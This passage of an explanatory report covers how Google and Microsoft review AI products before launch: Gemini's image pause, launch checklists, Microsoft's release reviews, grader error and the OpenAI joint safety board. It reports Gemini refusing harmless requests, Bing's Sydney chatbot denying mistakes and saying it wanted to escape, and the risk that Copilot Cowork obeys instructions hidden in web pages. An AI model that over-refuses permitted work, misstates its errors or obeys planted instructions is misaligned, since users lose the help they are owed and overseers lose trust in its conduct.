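Google was meanwhile making these reviews part of enterprise risk management, the system a company uses to track its legal, financial and operational risks. A single pre-launch process checked early designs against existing law, upcoming legislation, industry standards and the AI Principles. Google said the system supported "first-line reviews of AI-related issues". In risk management, the first line is usually the business unit that creates a risk, the second is compliance staff and the third is auditors. If Google meant the term this way, product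 teams or people close to them reviewed issues first, and specialists saw only what those teams passed on. That would fit the plan in Google's leaked 2022 slides to let development teams review their own work.

### Gemini's image generator

Google added image generation to its chatbot on 1 February 2024, a week before it renamed Bard as Gemini. The feature ran on Imagen 2, a successor to the model that Google had withheld. Within three weeks, users were posting its pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms and of American Founding Fathers who were not white. Others found that the chatbot refused requests to draw white people. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. It began to restore the ability in late August, starting with paying users.

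Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of search, explained the cause in a blog post the day after the pause. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want a range. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests.

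Both faults look like corrections that went too far. Google's staff knew from testing Imagen that they had to correct a bias towards lighter skin and Western stereotypes. The natural test is to request many pictures of a doctor or an engineer and count who appears. A generator that varies people in every picture does very well on this test, even if it also varies them in pictures where that makes no sense.

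Suppose a test has 900 open prompts, such as "a doctor", for which an image generator should show a range of people, and 100 historical prompts, such as "a German soldier in 1943", for which it should not.

| How the generator behaves | Score on the 900 open prompts | Score on the 100 historical prompts | Score on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never varies people | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Always varies people | 100% | 0% | 90% |
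| Varies people only when the prompt leaves it open | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A tester who uses only open prompts cannot tell the generator that always varies people from the one that varies them only when it makes sense. Adding the historical prompts helps only if someone looks at their results separately, because a generator that got all of them wrong would still score 90% overall. That is above the fairness score that Gennai had suggested might be enough for a launch.

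The excessive caution could have escaped notice in a similar way. If testers counted only harmful images, a model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score.

This failure was common enough to find without millions of prompts, though more testing of the same kind would not have helped. If Gemini had mishandled half of all historical requests, five such requests would have had about a 97% chance of exposing the problem. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told an audience of programmers in March that the company had "messed up", mostly because it had not tested thoroughly.

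Google already knew how to test for overcorrection, because it had used the bands and sports teams in its translation dataset to do so. The team behind Lookout, an app that describes photographs to blind people, had also written a rule that depended on the user's request. The app leaves out the gender of anyone pictured unless the user asks, and then offers its best guess. The team settled on this rule after several rounds of feedback from blind, trans and non-binary people. But Lookout answers questions about one photograph at a time, while the Gemini team had to anticipate requests for any scene in history.

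According to Google's description of its rules, the image generator should have gone through an AI Principles review. Raghavan's post did not mention one. Reviewers may have missed the problem, or seen it and been overruled. Gennai's team was broken up a few weeks earlier, but that is not a good explanation, because most of the testing for a 1 February launch must have happened by then.

### Standard requirements for every launch

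Sundar Pichai told employees at the end of February that Gemini's biased responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes and better launch processes. In an April memo to staff, *Building for our AI future*, he announced that Google would standardise launch requirements for AI features, spend more on red teaming and run broader evaluations.

Pichai also moved the Responsible AI teams in Google Research to DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety, as most of Gennai's had. The Register reported in *Google squashes AI teams together in push for fresh models* (2024) that the Responsible AI staff were expected to play a larger role earlier in developing new models.

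Specialists inside DeepMind could see a model while its developers could still change it easily, which helps with faults that come from tuning, like Gemini's. But they would report to the organisation that builds the models and wants them released. Staff in trust and safety were more separate from the developers but had less chance to influence a model before it was nearly finished.

Standard requirements also let reviewers ask product teams to show that they have complied, instead of persuading each one to accept a remedy. This matters a great deal when there are hundreds of launches a year. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) gives the example of an application that generates audio or video, which must include a reliable way to mark its output as artificial, such as Google's SynthID watermark. An application open to minors may need parental supervision and age-appropriate content.

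A checklist covers only the problems somebody has thought of, and a requirement to test historical images is easier to think of after February 2024. Google tries to make up for this with red teaming and a pre-launch risk assessment, which identifies applications whose risks are large or new enough to need specialised testing. A content red team formed to look for unexpected problems had completed more than 150 exercises by February 2025. It completed more than 350 in 2025 alone, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). These figures show a growing effort but, like the figure of 500 reviews, don't show how often a finding delayed a product.

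A month after Pichai's memo, Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) described how the parts of this work were meant to fit together in four phases. In "Research", staff study possible harms and ways to measure them. In "Design", developers build in content policies, tuning and filters. "Govern" covers risk assessment, red teaming and monitoring. In "Share", Google publishes technical reports and model cards.

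Google's launch review falls under "Govern" and has two levels. Assessors first document the benefits and harms of the different uses a model might have. They then assess each application separately, because a model that is acceptable in a tool for artists may be unsuitable in one that predicts disasters. This approach suits a model used in many products, but it depends on assessors anticipating those uses at the first level.

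Google's public policy site describes responsible deployment as "not a single event" but a process that runs from early research to monitoring after release. Problems arise at every stage, and a reviewer who first sees a product the week before launch can do little except object. But without a single decision point, it can also be hard to identify who had the authority to stop a launch.

Google's later reports are clearer than its earlier ones about who makes the launch decision. In the 2025 report, "executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI" make it after studying the test results, safeguards and remaining risks. A year later, Google named DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves the release of models. Applications go through a company-wide launch system, central expert risk reviews and forums for particular kinds of product.

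Model releases therefore have a sign-off in the strict sense, which many of Google's earlier reviews lacked. The body that signs off is part of the laboratory that built the model. Google says its expert reviews of applications confirm that a product meets its standards, but it is less clear whether the experts can block a product that does not.

### What a reviewer can refuse on principle

Google's 2018 AI Principles ended with four kinds of application that the company would not design or deploy:

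- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google removed this list on 4 February 2025. In a post announcing the new principles, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. The new text has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. It still mentions international law and human rights, as things that human oversight and due diligence should help uphold.

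Google's remaining general test for pursuing AI is whether "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". The 2018 principles had almost the same wording, but only one of their four bans, the one on harmful technologies, made an exception for products that passed the test. A reviewer who received a proposal for a weapon could cite the ban on weapons, and the product team would have had to argue that its product was not a weapon. Since 2025, the team can argue that the weapon does more good than harm, and executives decide whether the team is right.

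The old list banned technologies with a harmful purpose, which made it hard to apply to general-purpose models because they have no single purpose. An army could use a chatbot to help choose targets, and the chatbot would still not be a weapon by Google's definition. The bans were most useful against custom products or contracts that stated a forbidden use, so removing them affects government deals more than public launches like Gemini's.

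One such deal caused a dispute in 2026. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a former employee's campaign to keep Google from signing a military AI agreement. The former employee, who "wanted AI ethics commitments to hold under pressure", says the Pentagon was pressing AI companies for deals with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. This is one participant's version, but Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) also reported an employee revolt over DeepMind's defence work. After the 2025 change, employees who wanted a ban on weapons had to ask Google for a new promise, whereas earlier they could have asked it to keep a published one.

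Reviewers can still object to a product on firmer grounds than that its risks outweigh its benefits. It may break the law, lack a required safeguard or produce material that Google's content policies forbid, such as images of child sexual abuse. Google's Frontier Safety Framework adds limits tied to a model's dangerous abilities. These grounds all concern how a product behaves or what it can do, and under Google's published principles, reviewers can no longer reject a product simply because of its purpose.

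### Diluted, or absorbed into compliance

Critics can argue that Google's reviewers steadily lost standing. Google split its best-known review team, removed the bans that gave reviewers their clearest grounds for refusal, and left model approvals with the laboratory that makes the models. In August 2026, it also decided to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

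The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* relays a Wall Street Journal report based on an internal email and message boards. Some members feared losing access to Gemini's developers and, with it, the knowledge they needed to ask the right questions. Several asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company replied that many teams work on safety and that bringing its responsibility teams "closer together" would strengthen their influence on models and products.

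Google has made reasonable arguments for moving specialists in opposite directions. In 2024 it moved specialists to DeepMind to be near the models, and in 2026 it planned to move specialists away from DeepMind to be near each other. The later decision came during a wider shake-up that Pichai and Hassabis had announced at the start of August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that it came with a call to "accelerate all this work", and that some DeepMind employees saw it as a further loss for a once-independent unit.

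Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines in the preceding months. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that this was because coding ability had not been given enough priority, so safety reviews do not seem to have caused the delays. The missed deadlines are therefore poor evidence that reviewers had the power to hold back a model, or that Google moved the reviewers to prevent delays.

Google's defenders can answer that a small ethics team could not have examined every chatbot feature at a company this size. Launch requirements apply whether or not a product team asks for advice. Named executives make the decisions, and outside auditors have certified the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. In a job advertisement titled *Senior Standards and Governance Manager, DeepMind*, Google seeks someone to translate new standards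 "into launch and compliance practices". Companies handle privacy and security reviews in much the same way, and few people would want those to be voluntary again.

The second account describes the procedure better. A generative product at Google in 2026 was much more likely to face a compulsory check than a similar product in 2021, when most reviews were voluntary. But compliance staff enforce rules that other people write, and their better-organised process had four fewer rules to enforce after Google deleted its four bans. The executives who weigh a product's benefits against its risks are also responsible for how well Google competes.

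## Microsoft adds a generative AI review to its Sensitive Uses programme

Microsoft already required its employees to report high-stakes uses of AI when generative models arrived, so unlike Google, it did not have to make a voluntary review compulsory. It did have difficulty with the volume of reviews, because its Sensitive Uses programme, set up in 2017, gives close attention to a limited number of projects, and in 2023 the company was adding generative models to many of its products at once. That year it created a separate review for generative releases, which by mid-2026 was receiving nearly 2,500 cases a year.

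Most of the evidence comes from Microsoft's yearly transparency reports, so the company chose both the figures and the examples.

### What counts as a sensitive use

According to Microsoft's 2024 report, employees must report a project if its reasonably foreseeable use or misuse could:

- have a serious effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
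- restrict or undermine someone's human rights

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* gives an example of each: a system that prioritises access to healthcare, one that issues safety alerts in industrial workplaces, and computer vision in public spaces, which could restrict the right to assemble.

Because the rule covers misuse, a team cannot avoid it by leaving an awkward use off its impact assessment. Applied literally, though, the rule would cover every general-purpose chatbot, since people will foreseeably ask any of them about chest pain or a visa application. Microsoft's 2026 report describes a Sensitive Uses review of Copilot Health, a separate space for health questions inside its Copilot chatbot. The report says people already ask Microsoft's consumer products more than 50 million health questions a day, so this use was widespread before the product built for it reached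 reviewers. Microsoft's published triggers don't specify how likely or how serious a use must be before it counts, so someone has to make that judgment.

Once a team reports a project, the Sensitive Uses staff check whether it meets a trigger. If it does, they work through the risks with the product team. Particularly high-impact cases also go to the Sensitive Uses Panel, which draws on researchers, engineers and policy staff who know about human rights, social science, privacy and security. The staff then issue project-specific requirements that often go beyond the company's general rules.

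The review process depends on people reporting their own projects. Microsoft has tried to make this easier with Responsible AI Champions, employees in product groups who know the rules and help colleagues apply them. It also updated its whistleblower policy in the year to mid-2026 to cover concerns about AI. Neither step shows how many projects missed a review they should have had.

### Copilot for Security and other cases

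Copilot for Security is a generative AI tool that helps analysts investigate cyberattacks. Its product team completed an impact assessment with help from a champion and concluded that the tool might meet a trigger. The team reported this early in development, and the Sensitive Uses staff agreed.

One risk they identified was that analysts would come across offensive or dangerous material. Consumer chatbots usually filter it out, but security analysts may need to look at malicious code to do their jobs. The product team therefore made the tool show such material when an analyst asks for it. The team also reworded on-screen messages to discourage analysts from trusting the answers too much, and refined its measures of "grounding", which is how closely an answer follows its source material. As Microsoft released the tool in stages, the team reviewed new problems every week.

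A standard checklist would probably have worked badly here, so the case gives reasonable support for tailored requirements. But Microsoft doesn't say which trigger applied or what the product team would have done without the review. The reviewers may have changed the product a great deal or mostly endorsed what its designers already wanted.

Smart Impression, a tool for radiologists, drafts the "impression", the part of a radiology report that summarises the important findings. The tool must stay off until a radiologist invokes it, and a radiologist must review and approve each draft before it can enter a patient's record. Microsoft first tried it with more than 100 American radiologists, on 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with minor edits or none.

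Those figures suggest that the tool is useful, but are weaker evidence that it is safe. Radiologists who trust the tool too much will also accept its drafts unchanged, and Microsoft lists over-reliance among the risks that its health reviews look for. An error rate for the accepted drafts would help show whether radiologists accepted them because they were accurate or because they trusted the tool too much. Practising radiologists did check drafts for discrepancies, such as a finding that was missing from the original report, but Microsoft gave no rate.

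In other cases, the team found one part of an open-ended product that it could restrict. Copilot Voice, which Microsoft launched in October 2024, lets people talk to Copilot using the audio abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Reviewers worried that the system might imitate a real person's voice. The product team added a check that compares the outgoing voice with the voices users can choose from, and blocks the audio if the difference is large. Google had done something similar with its face filter for Imagen.

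### A review for every generative release

A generative product can need review even if it meets none of the three Sensitive Uses triggers. For example, a shop's chatbot is unlikely to injure anyone, but it could insult customers or invent a refund policy.

In 2023 Microsoft used its Responsible AI Standard to draw up requirements for generative AI. Under these requirements, which follow a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency, product teams must "map, measure and manage" risks. To map them, a team completes an impact assessment, goes through privacy and security reviews, and has testers attack the system. To measure them, it counts how often each problem occurs and checks whether the safeguards reduce it. To manage them, it adds filters, instructions to the model and warnings to users, releases the product in stages, and keeps a technical means of rolling it back. Senior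 experts then examine the results and can add recommendations or requirements before launch. Questions about OpenAI's models also went to a safety board that the two companies shared.

Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* explains the decision to centralise this work. As Copilot spread across the company's products, executives wanted every release to meet the same standard, without each team building its own tests and filters. Sarah Bird, who leads responsible AI work on the products, said the aim was "getting it right once" and then reusing the lessons. Central reviewers can also recognise weaknesses they have already seen in other products. However, a mistake in a shared filter can affect every product that relies on it.

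The article describes reviewers evaluating and approving releases, which suggests that they sign off on them. Microsoft's 2024 report describes their role in softer terms. When the experts find a gap, they "agree on further mitigations and next steps" with product teams and leaders. It is unclear who decides if they cannot agree.

The team measured some of the improvements in Copilot Studio, which lets customers build their own chatbots without programming. Before the product's release, the team found that these chatbots passed 88.6% of tests on questions within their subject. It raised this to 95.7% by changing the instructions given to the model, cutting failures by about three fifths. Citation accuracy improved less, from 85% to 90%.

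A test of Microsoft Designer, an image generator, is harder to interpret. NewsGuard, an organisation that rates news sources, tried to make it illustrate false stories about politics and elections. About 33 of the 275 images (12%) were problematic. Microsoft improved the safeguards, reused NewsGuard's prompts and reported that the share had fallen to 3.6%, which would be 10 images out of 275. Because the engineers knew which prompts had failed, they may have fixed mainly those prompts rather than the underlying weakness. New prompts from NewsGuard would have been a better test.

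Microsoft sometimes chose to block too much. When its staff tested MAI-Image-1, an image model from 2025, they noticed that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, even though the prompt didn't mention them. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would reject some harmless images. This choice is defensible where child safety is concerned, but Gemini's refusals in 2024 had shown that blocking too much is also a problem, and Microsoft doesn't report how many harmless images the filter now blocks.

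### How the automated tests work

Expert reviewers cannot read enough conversations to measure rare problems in hundreds of products, so Microsoft automated much of the measuring. One AI model simulates a hostile user in conversations with the product, often over several turns. A separate model grades the product's answers using instructions written by human experts. The score is the share of answers graded as harmful. Staff compare a sample of the model's grades with human grades and adjust the grading model where they differ.

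An imperfect grader can badly distort a low rate. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful answers, $c$ the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. The measured share is then

$$m = cp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and the grader flags 90% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 2.9% of all answers. If engineers then cut the true harmful share to 0.1%, the grader will still flag about 2.1%, so a tenfold reduction in harmful answers lowers the measured share by only about a quarter.

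Testers who know $c$ and $f$ can recover the true share, since $p = (m-f)/(c-f)$. This is one reason the comparison with human graders is important. The comparison is hardest to do well for rare harms. If people check 1,000 answers and 1% are harmful, they have only about ten harmful answers for estimating what share the grader catches. The checked answers must also include the kinds of harm that the grader tends to miss.

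Microsoft's Sociotechnical Alignment Center, which applies social science methods to AI testing, found significant gaps in the validity of common red-teaming metrics and of grading by AI models. According to Microsoft's 2026 report, common approaches can lead to "unreliable conclusions about system safety". The company responded by developing tools that make testers define a harm precisely before they measure it. These tools should reduce vague grading, but they won't help with harms that nobody has defined.

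Human testers are better able to find new problems. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which works independently of the product teams, carried out 67 operations in 2024, while the release review received more than 1,300 cases. That is about one operation for every 19 cases, so most releases can't have had an independent red team operation of their own. However, an operation on one model can benefit several products, and product teams also do their own red teaming with expert guidance.

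Red teaming and automated tests can work well together. Testers of Phi-4 Multimodal, a small Microsoft model that accepts speech, found that it would guess sensitive attributes, such as personality or country of origin, from a speaker's voice. It did so for 27% of the test prompts. Adding an instruction not to make such guesses reduced the rate to 0.4%. However, Microsoft also released the model for download, and developers who run it themselves can leave the instruction out.

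### How many cases Microsoft reviews

Microsoft publishes more about its caseload than Google does, but its periods don't line up. These are the main figures from the three reports:

| Period | Sensitive Uses cases | Share on generative AI or agents | Generative release cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | over 900 | not published for the whole period | not published |
| 2023 alone | 300 | nearly 70% generative | not published |
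| 2024 | not published | 77% generative | over 1,300 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | over 450 | more than 30% on agents | nearly 2,500 |
| 2019 to June 2026 | over 1,900 | not published for the whole period | not published |

If the 900 cases run to the end of 2023, about 600 of them came in the four years before 2023, or 150 a year, so the programme's workload doubled in 2023. The exact figure for 2024 can't be recovered, but subtracting 900 and 450 from the total of 1,900 leaves about 550 cases for the 18 months from January 2024 to June 2025, or roughly 370 a year. These totals are rounded, so the estimate could be off by several dozen cases.

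The release review's caseload grew much faster than that of Sensitive Uses. It rose by about 92% between 2024 and the year to June 2026. The midpoints of those periods are 18 months apart, so the annual growth rate was about 55%. Sensitive Uses cases rose from 300 to 450 over two and a half years, measured the same way, or about 18% a year. There is no published count of generative releases for the first half of 2025.

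Even if every Sensitive Uses case in the latest year had covered one generative release, fewer than one in five generative releases would have had this closer review. The proportion is similar for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools or other software. About 750 generative releases involved agents, compared with roughly 135 Sensitive Uses cases. Coverage could be higher, because a single case may include several releases. Still, being an agent was apparently not enough to make a product a sensitive use.

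Copilot Cowork did qualify because it can send emails, schedule meetings and carry out other tasks by itself in a worker's Microsoft 365 account. Users must approve any action that sends or changes content, unless their original instructions gave permission. The main danger is that Cowork will obey instructions hidden in a web page or message it reads. A user who gives broad permission at the start removes a check that might catch this. Microsoft added other defences, including warnings about suspected attacks, and reported that tests showed "a higher degree of resistance", but it gave no figures and did not say what it was comparing against.

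None of the three reports' chapters on release decisions gives the number of products that reviewers refused or delayed. It is also unclear what counts as a case, because Microsoft describes the 2,500 generative cases both as releases that it "assessed" and as submissions made "to receive guidance". The total may or may not include products that teams abandoned after difficult questions. The case studies don't resolve this, because they all concern products that Microsoft released.

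### How volume changed the process

Reviewers receive 2,500 cases a year, or about ten every working day. The Responsible AI Council, a group of senior executives led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets quarterly, so it can oversee the system but can hardly decide individual launches.

In 2024 Microsoft introduced an internal workflow tool that gathers the Standard's requirements in one place, and in September it added a dashboard that tracks which teams have completed them. Champions and other employees also began preparing product teams before those teams met the reviewers. Many new cases came from teams replacing the model behind an existing product. Microsoft's 2022 Standard had not required a new impact assessment for such changes, but the release review seems to have covered some of them.

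After a case was prepared, someone still had to decide how much scrutiny it needed. Microsoft automated more of this step during the year to June 2026. An employee answers a few factual questions, and the system assigns the case a set of requirements that matches its risk. Experts can then spend less time on low-risk releases.

Factual questions are easier to answer accurately than those on the older forms, which asked teams to imagine harms. For example, a team can more easily establish whether a product remembers users between conversations than whether its memory might hurt them, and a team in a hurry has less room to give a misleading answer. Factual questions also help employees with no training in AI risk. But they miss any feature their designers didn't think to ask about, and one wrong answer can lead to the wrong requirements for a product. If this happened in 1% of cases, it would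 affect 25 releases a year. Microsoft added quality checks to catch these errors but has not published how often the checks change a result.

In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI, which runs Sensitive Uses, started an Emerging Technologies programme to write early guidance on features too new to have rules. These include memory and computer use, where a model operates software through the screen. The guidance can later become a formal requirement.

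In 2026, Microsoft described a rewritten version of its Responsible AI Standard. The company wrote the first version in 2019 and published a revised one in 2022. It added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and more guidance over the next two years, so product teams had a growing number of documents to follow. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the replacement.

The new Standard distinguishes between AI models, the platforms developers use to build with them, and finished applications. Each has core requirements that always apply. The first is to "know" the technology, which means identifying abilities or uses that need further checks. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as agents or the most advanced models, for which Microsoft also has a Frontier Governance Framework. One set of scenario requirements covers chatbots that hold open-ended, personal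 conversations over many sessions. It requires techniques to stop them behaving as if they were human and sets limits meant to prevent emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

Under this arrangement, Microsoft can add a scenario when a new ability appears without changing the core requirements. The arrangement also suits general-purpose models better than a form based on intended uses, because a team can say whether its model controls a computer even if it can't say what people will do with the model. The two approaches still overlap, since Sensitive Uses still covers effects on people.

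The Standard also has a new chapter for AI that Microsoft buys from other companies and deploys itself. *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some of the company's strictest measures now apply to systems with significant cyber uses. It also reports that Microsoft wants to oversee agents continuously throughout a product's life, because their risks can change as they interact with users and other systems. More monitoring is sensible for such products, but it does not replace a decision about whether to launch them.

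### Limited Access: reviewing customers' uses

Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models to other companies through Azure, its cloud service. Its internal reviewers cannot assess products that those customers have not built yet, so Microsoft used a second control, called Limited Access, to vet the customers and their plans.

When the Azure OpenAI Service became generally available in January 2023, developers had to apply to use it, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Launches Azure OpenAI* (2023). An earlier version of the rules, Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, required customers to select every intended use from a list and confirm that their selections were accurate. Customers could use the models only for purposes they had registered, and had to submit another form to add one.

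In effect, Microsoft made customers state what they would use a general-purpose model for. A firm that registered a tool for summarising documents could not simply start using it to screen job applicants. The weakness was that Microsoft relied largely on what customers told it, although it could ask them to verify their answers again and monitored the service for abuse.

Microsoft still required general registration when it published its first transparency report in May 2024. The requirement had apparently ended by February 2025, when a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum told a customer that the form was no longer necessary, in a thread started by Efff dd (2025), *OpenAI per Subscription*. A forum answer is weak evidence for the date, but the current rules confirm the change. Under Microsoft's *Limited access*, Azure customers need to register only if they want to use a model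 that Microsoft has specifically restricted or to change certain safeguards.

All customers can adjust how sensitive the content filters are, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off, even partly, or to change the monitoring for abuse. Microsoft considers such requests only from customers who work with one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme. It rejects some of them, although the single complaint cited here does not show how often. In January 2025 a customer complained on the forum that Microsoft had rejected a request to remove filters the customer found too strict (nonplasmic, 2025, *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*).

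The restricted models have included some of OpenAI's newest. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* shows that customers had to register for o1, a reasoning model, in December 2024 and for GPT-5-Codex, a programming model, in September 2025. A year later, Microsoft also initially offered GPT-6 Astra through a limited access programme. Such restrictions may be for safety, but a company may also want to ration a new model while computing capacity is scarce. The Astra announcement did not give a reason.

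Microsoft still vets uses of some narrower services more closely. Its *Cognitive Services Limited Access* lists features that identify faces, recognise speakers or create synthetic voices. Government agencies must meet strict criteria to use face recognition, and customers may not use synthetic voices to impersonate politicians in misleading ways. Microsoft also makes an exception for OpenAI's models on its US government cloud, where *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud* requires customers to register every use. For most commercial customers, Microsoft no longer approves each use of a general-purpose model in advance and now relies on its contract terms, filters and monitoring.

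### The Ethics and Society layoff

Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, the same year it introduced the release review. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported the layoff from interviews with current and former employees. The team had helped product designers turn the company's AI principles into features. It had about 30 members at its largest, but a reorganisation in October 2022 had left only seven. The layoff did not affect the Office of Responsible AI.

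Critics feared that Microsoft would keep its written principles but lose the people who applied them to design. Microsoft replied that it had spent six years increasing the number of people in product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for those principles. It also praised the team's work.

Microsoft has a good case on headcount. Its "responsible AI community" grew from 350 to more than 400 members in the second half of 2023, an increase far larger than the seven people it had laid off. But the count starts after the layoff, and not all members are full-time reviewers. Many are champions and managers in the divisions that build the products. They can raise a problem early, as the champion for Copilot for Security did, but they also answer to executives who want to launch.

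Microsoft's caseload figures are good evidence that it kept reviewing products when it rushed to adopt generative AI, and that a growing number of products now go through review. They don't show whether anyone still does the work of the Ethics and Society team, or whether reviewers can overrule a determined product team. Google's reports have gaps, but the company did disclose that its reviewers had turned down credit-scoring projects. One comparable case from Microsoft would be better evidence of its reviewers' authority than another rise in the number of reviews.

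## The safety board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI

Microsoft's reviewers could order changes to Microsoft's products, but OpenAI built the models inside many of them. OpenAI could change GPT-4's behaviour through further training, while Microsoft wrote the instructions the model received in Bing, chose the filters and decided who could use it. A fault in Bing could therefore start at either company, and most of Microsoft's teams could not inspect the model to find it. Lokmat Times, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that only "a select few teams" at Microsoft had access to the code and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

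Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before release. Former OpenAI employees and directors have since alleged that Microsoft bypassed the board to test GPT-4 on users in India in 2022, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to exempt a later model from review.

### How the board was meant to work

Microsoft described the board to the British government in October 2023. According to its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the two companies had together defined capability thresholds, or levels of ability, and a model that reached one needed a joint review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment includes putting a finished model into a product, as Microsoft did with Bing, so the rule covered Microsoft's launches as well as OpenAI's.

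Staff from both companies documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including through red teaming and, where appropriate, tests by outsiders. The review also covered "model capability discovery", or finding out what the model could do. But a review was required only once a model reached a capability threshold, so someone must have estimated its abilities beforehand, and a low estimate could have kept it from the board. Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product, with the filters and instructions in place.

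Microsoft said the board's processes dated from 2021 and that the companies had used them for several models, including GPT-4. Its description did not list the board's members, give the thresholds, or explain what happened when the two companies disagreed. Former OpenAI staff and directors refer to the board's approval, which suggests a sign-off, but Microsoft described only a review.

### GPT-4 in India

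Microsoft was testing chatbots in Bing long before it announced one. In February 2023 it said that it had begun tests in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", according to Semafor. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported after the wider launch that the chatbot, known as Sydney, was already causing problems there by November 2022. Fortune (2023) described a hostile exchange between it and one Indian user. These reports don't establish which model the chatbot was using, and an old model might not have needed the joint board's review.

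The first public claim that Microsoft's test used GPT-4, then unreleased, came in June 2024, in a New York Times article that NZ Herald republished. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance research at OpenAI until that April, said some employees believed this. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval. He said the board later learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

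Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this, saying the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Shaw said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. The mention of a predecessor seems to conflict with Microsoft's statement to the British government, though the companies may have had a joint process before they had a board of that name.

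Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it. The claim gained support in March 2025, when Business Today (2025) reported on an extract from a forthcoming book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insider accounts. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the extract, Hagey wrote that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval and that Altman had failed to tell OpenAI's directors.

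In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* gives a second-hand account of it. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without clearance, after OpenAI had advised against it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". According to Madhyamam, Microsoft confirmed after the investigation was published that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

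If that is right, Shaw's main defence in 2024, that the test had involved no OpenAI model, was wrong. Madhyamam does not quote Microsoft's confirmation, so it is unclear whether the company also admitted that it had lacked the board's approval.

Microsoft's statement about "earlier models" suggests one way this could have happened without anyone intending to evade the board. Engineers could have put GPT-4 into an experiment that had been running since 2020 and seen the change as an update to an existing test, though this is only a guess.

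### Bing Chat goes public

Microsoft unveiled the new Bing on 7 February 2023, after a good deal of testing, and admitted people gradually from a waiting list. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) dates its first work on GPT-4 to late summer 2022, when its staff and OpenAI's tried to get harmful answers from the model with no added safeguards. Specialists then attacked the Bing product in "numerous rounds", and other testers looked for faults without trying to break it. Microsoft also simulated conversations and had GPT-4 label the harmful ones, much as it later did for its other products.

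The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about building an unreleased version of GPT-4 into its search engine, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* reports that the warning concerned "inaccurate or bizarre" responses.

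A GeekWire reporter saw the chatbot do impressive research, but also make basic mistakes repeatedly and deny that it was wrong. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it said that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that it wanted to escape from the search engine. Mollman (2023) reported that Roose felt "deeply unsettled".

Microsoft blamed the length of such conversations, saying that very long sessions could produce replies that were repetitive, unhelpful or not in the tone it intended. It called this problem "conversational drift" and first responded by limiting sessions to five turns, where a turn is one question and one reply.

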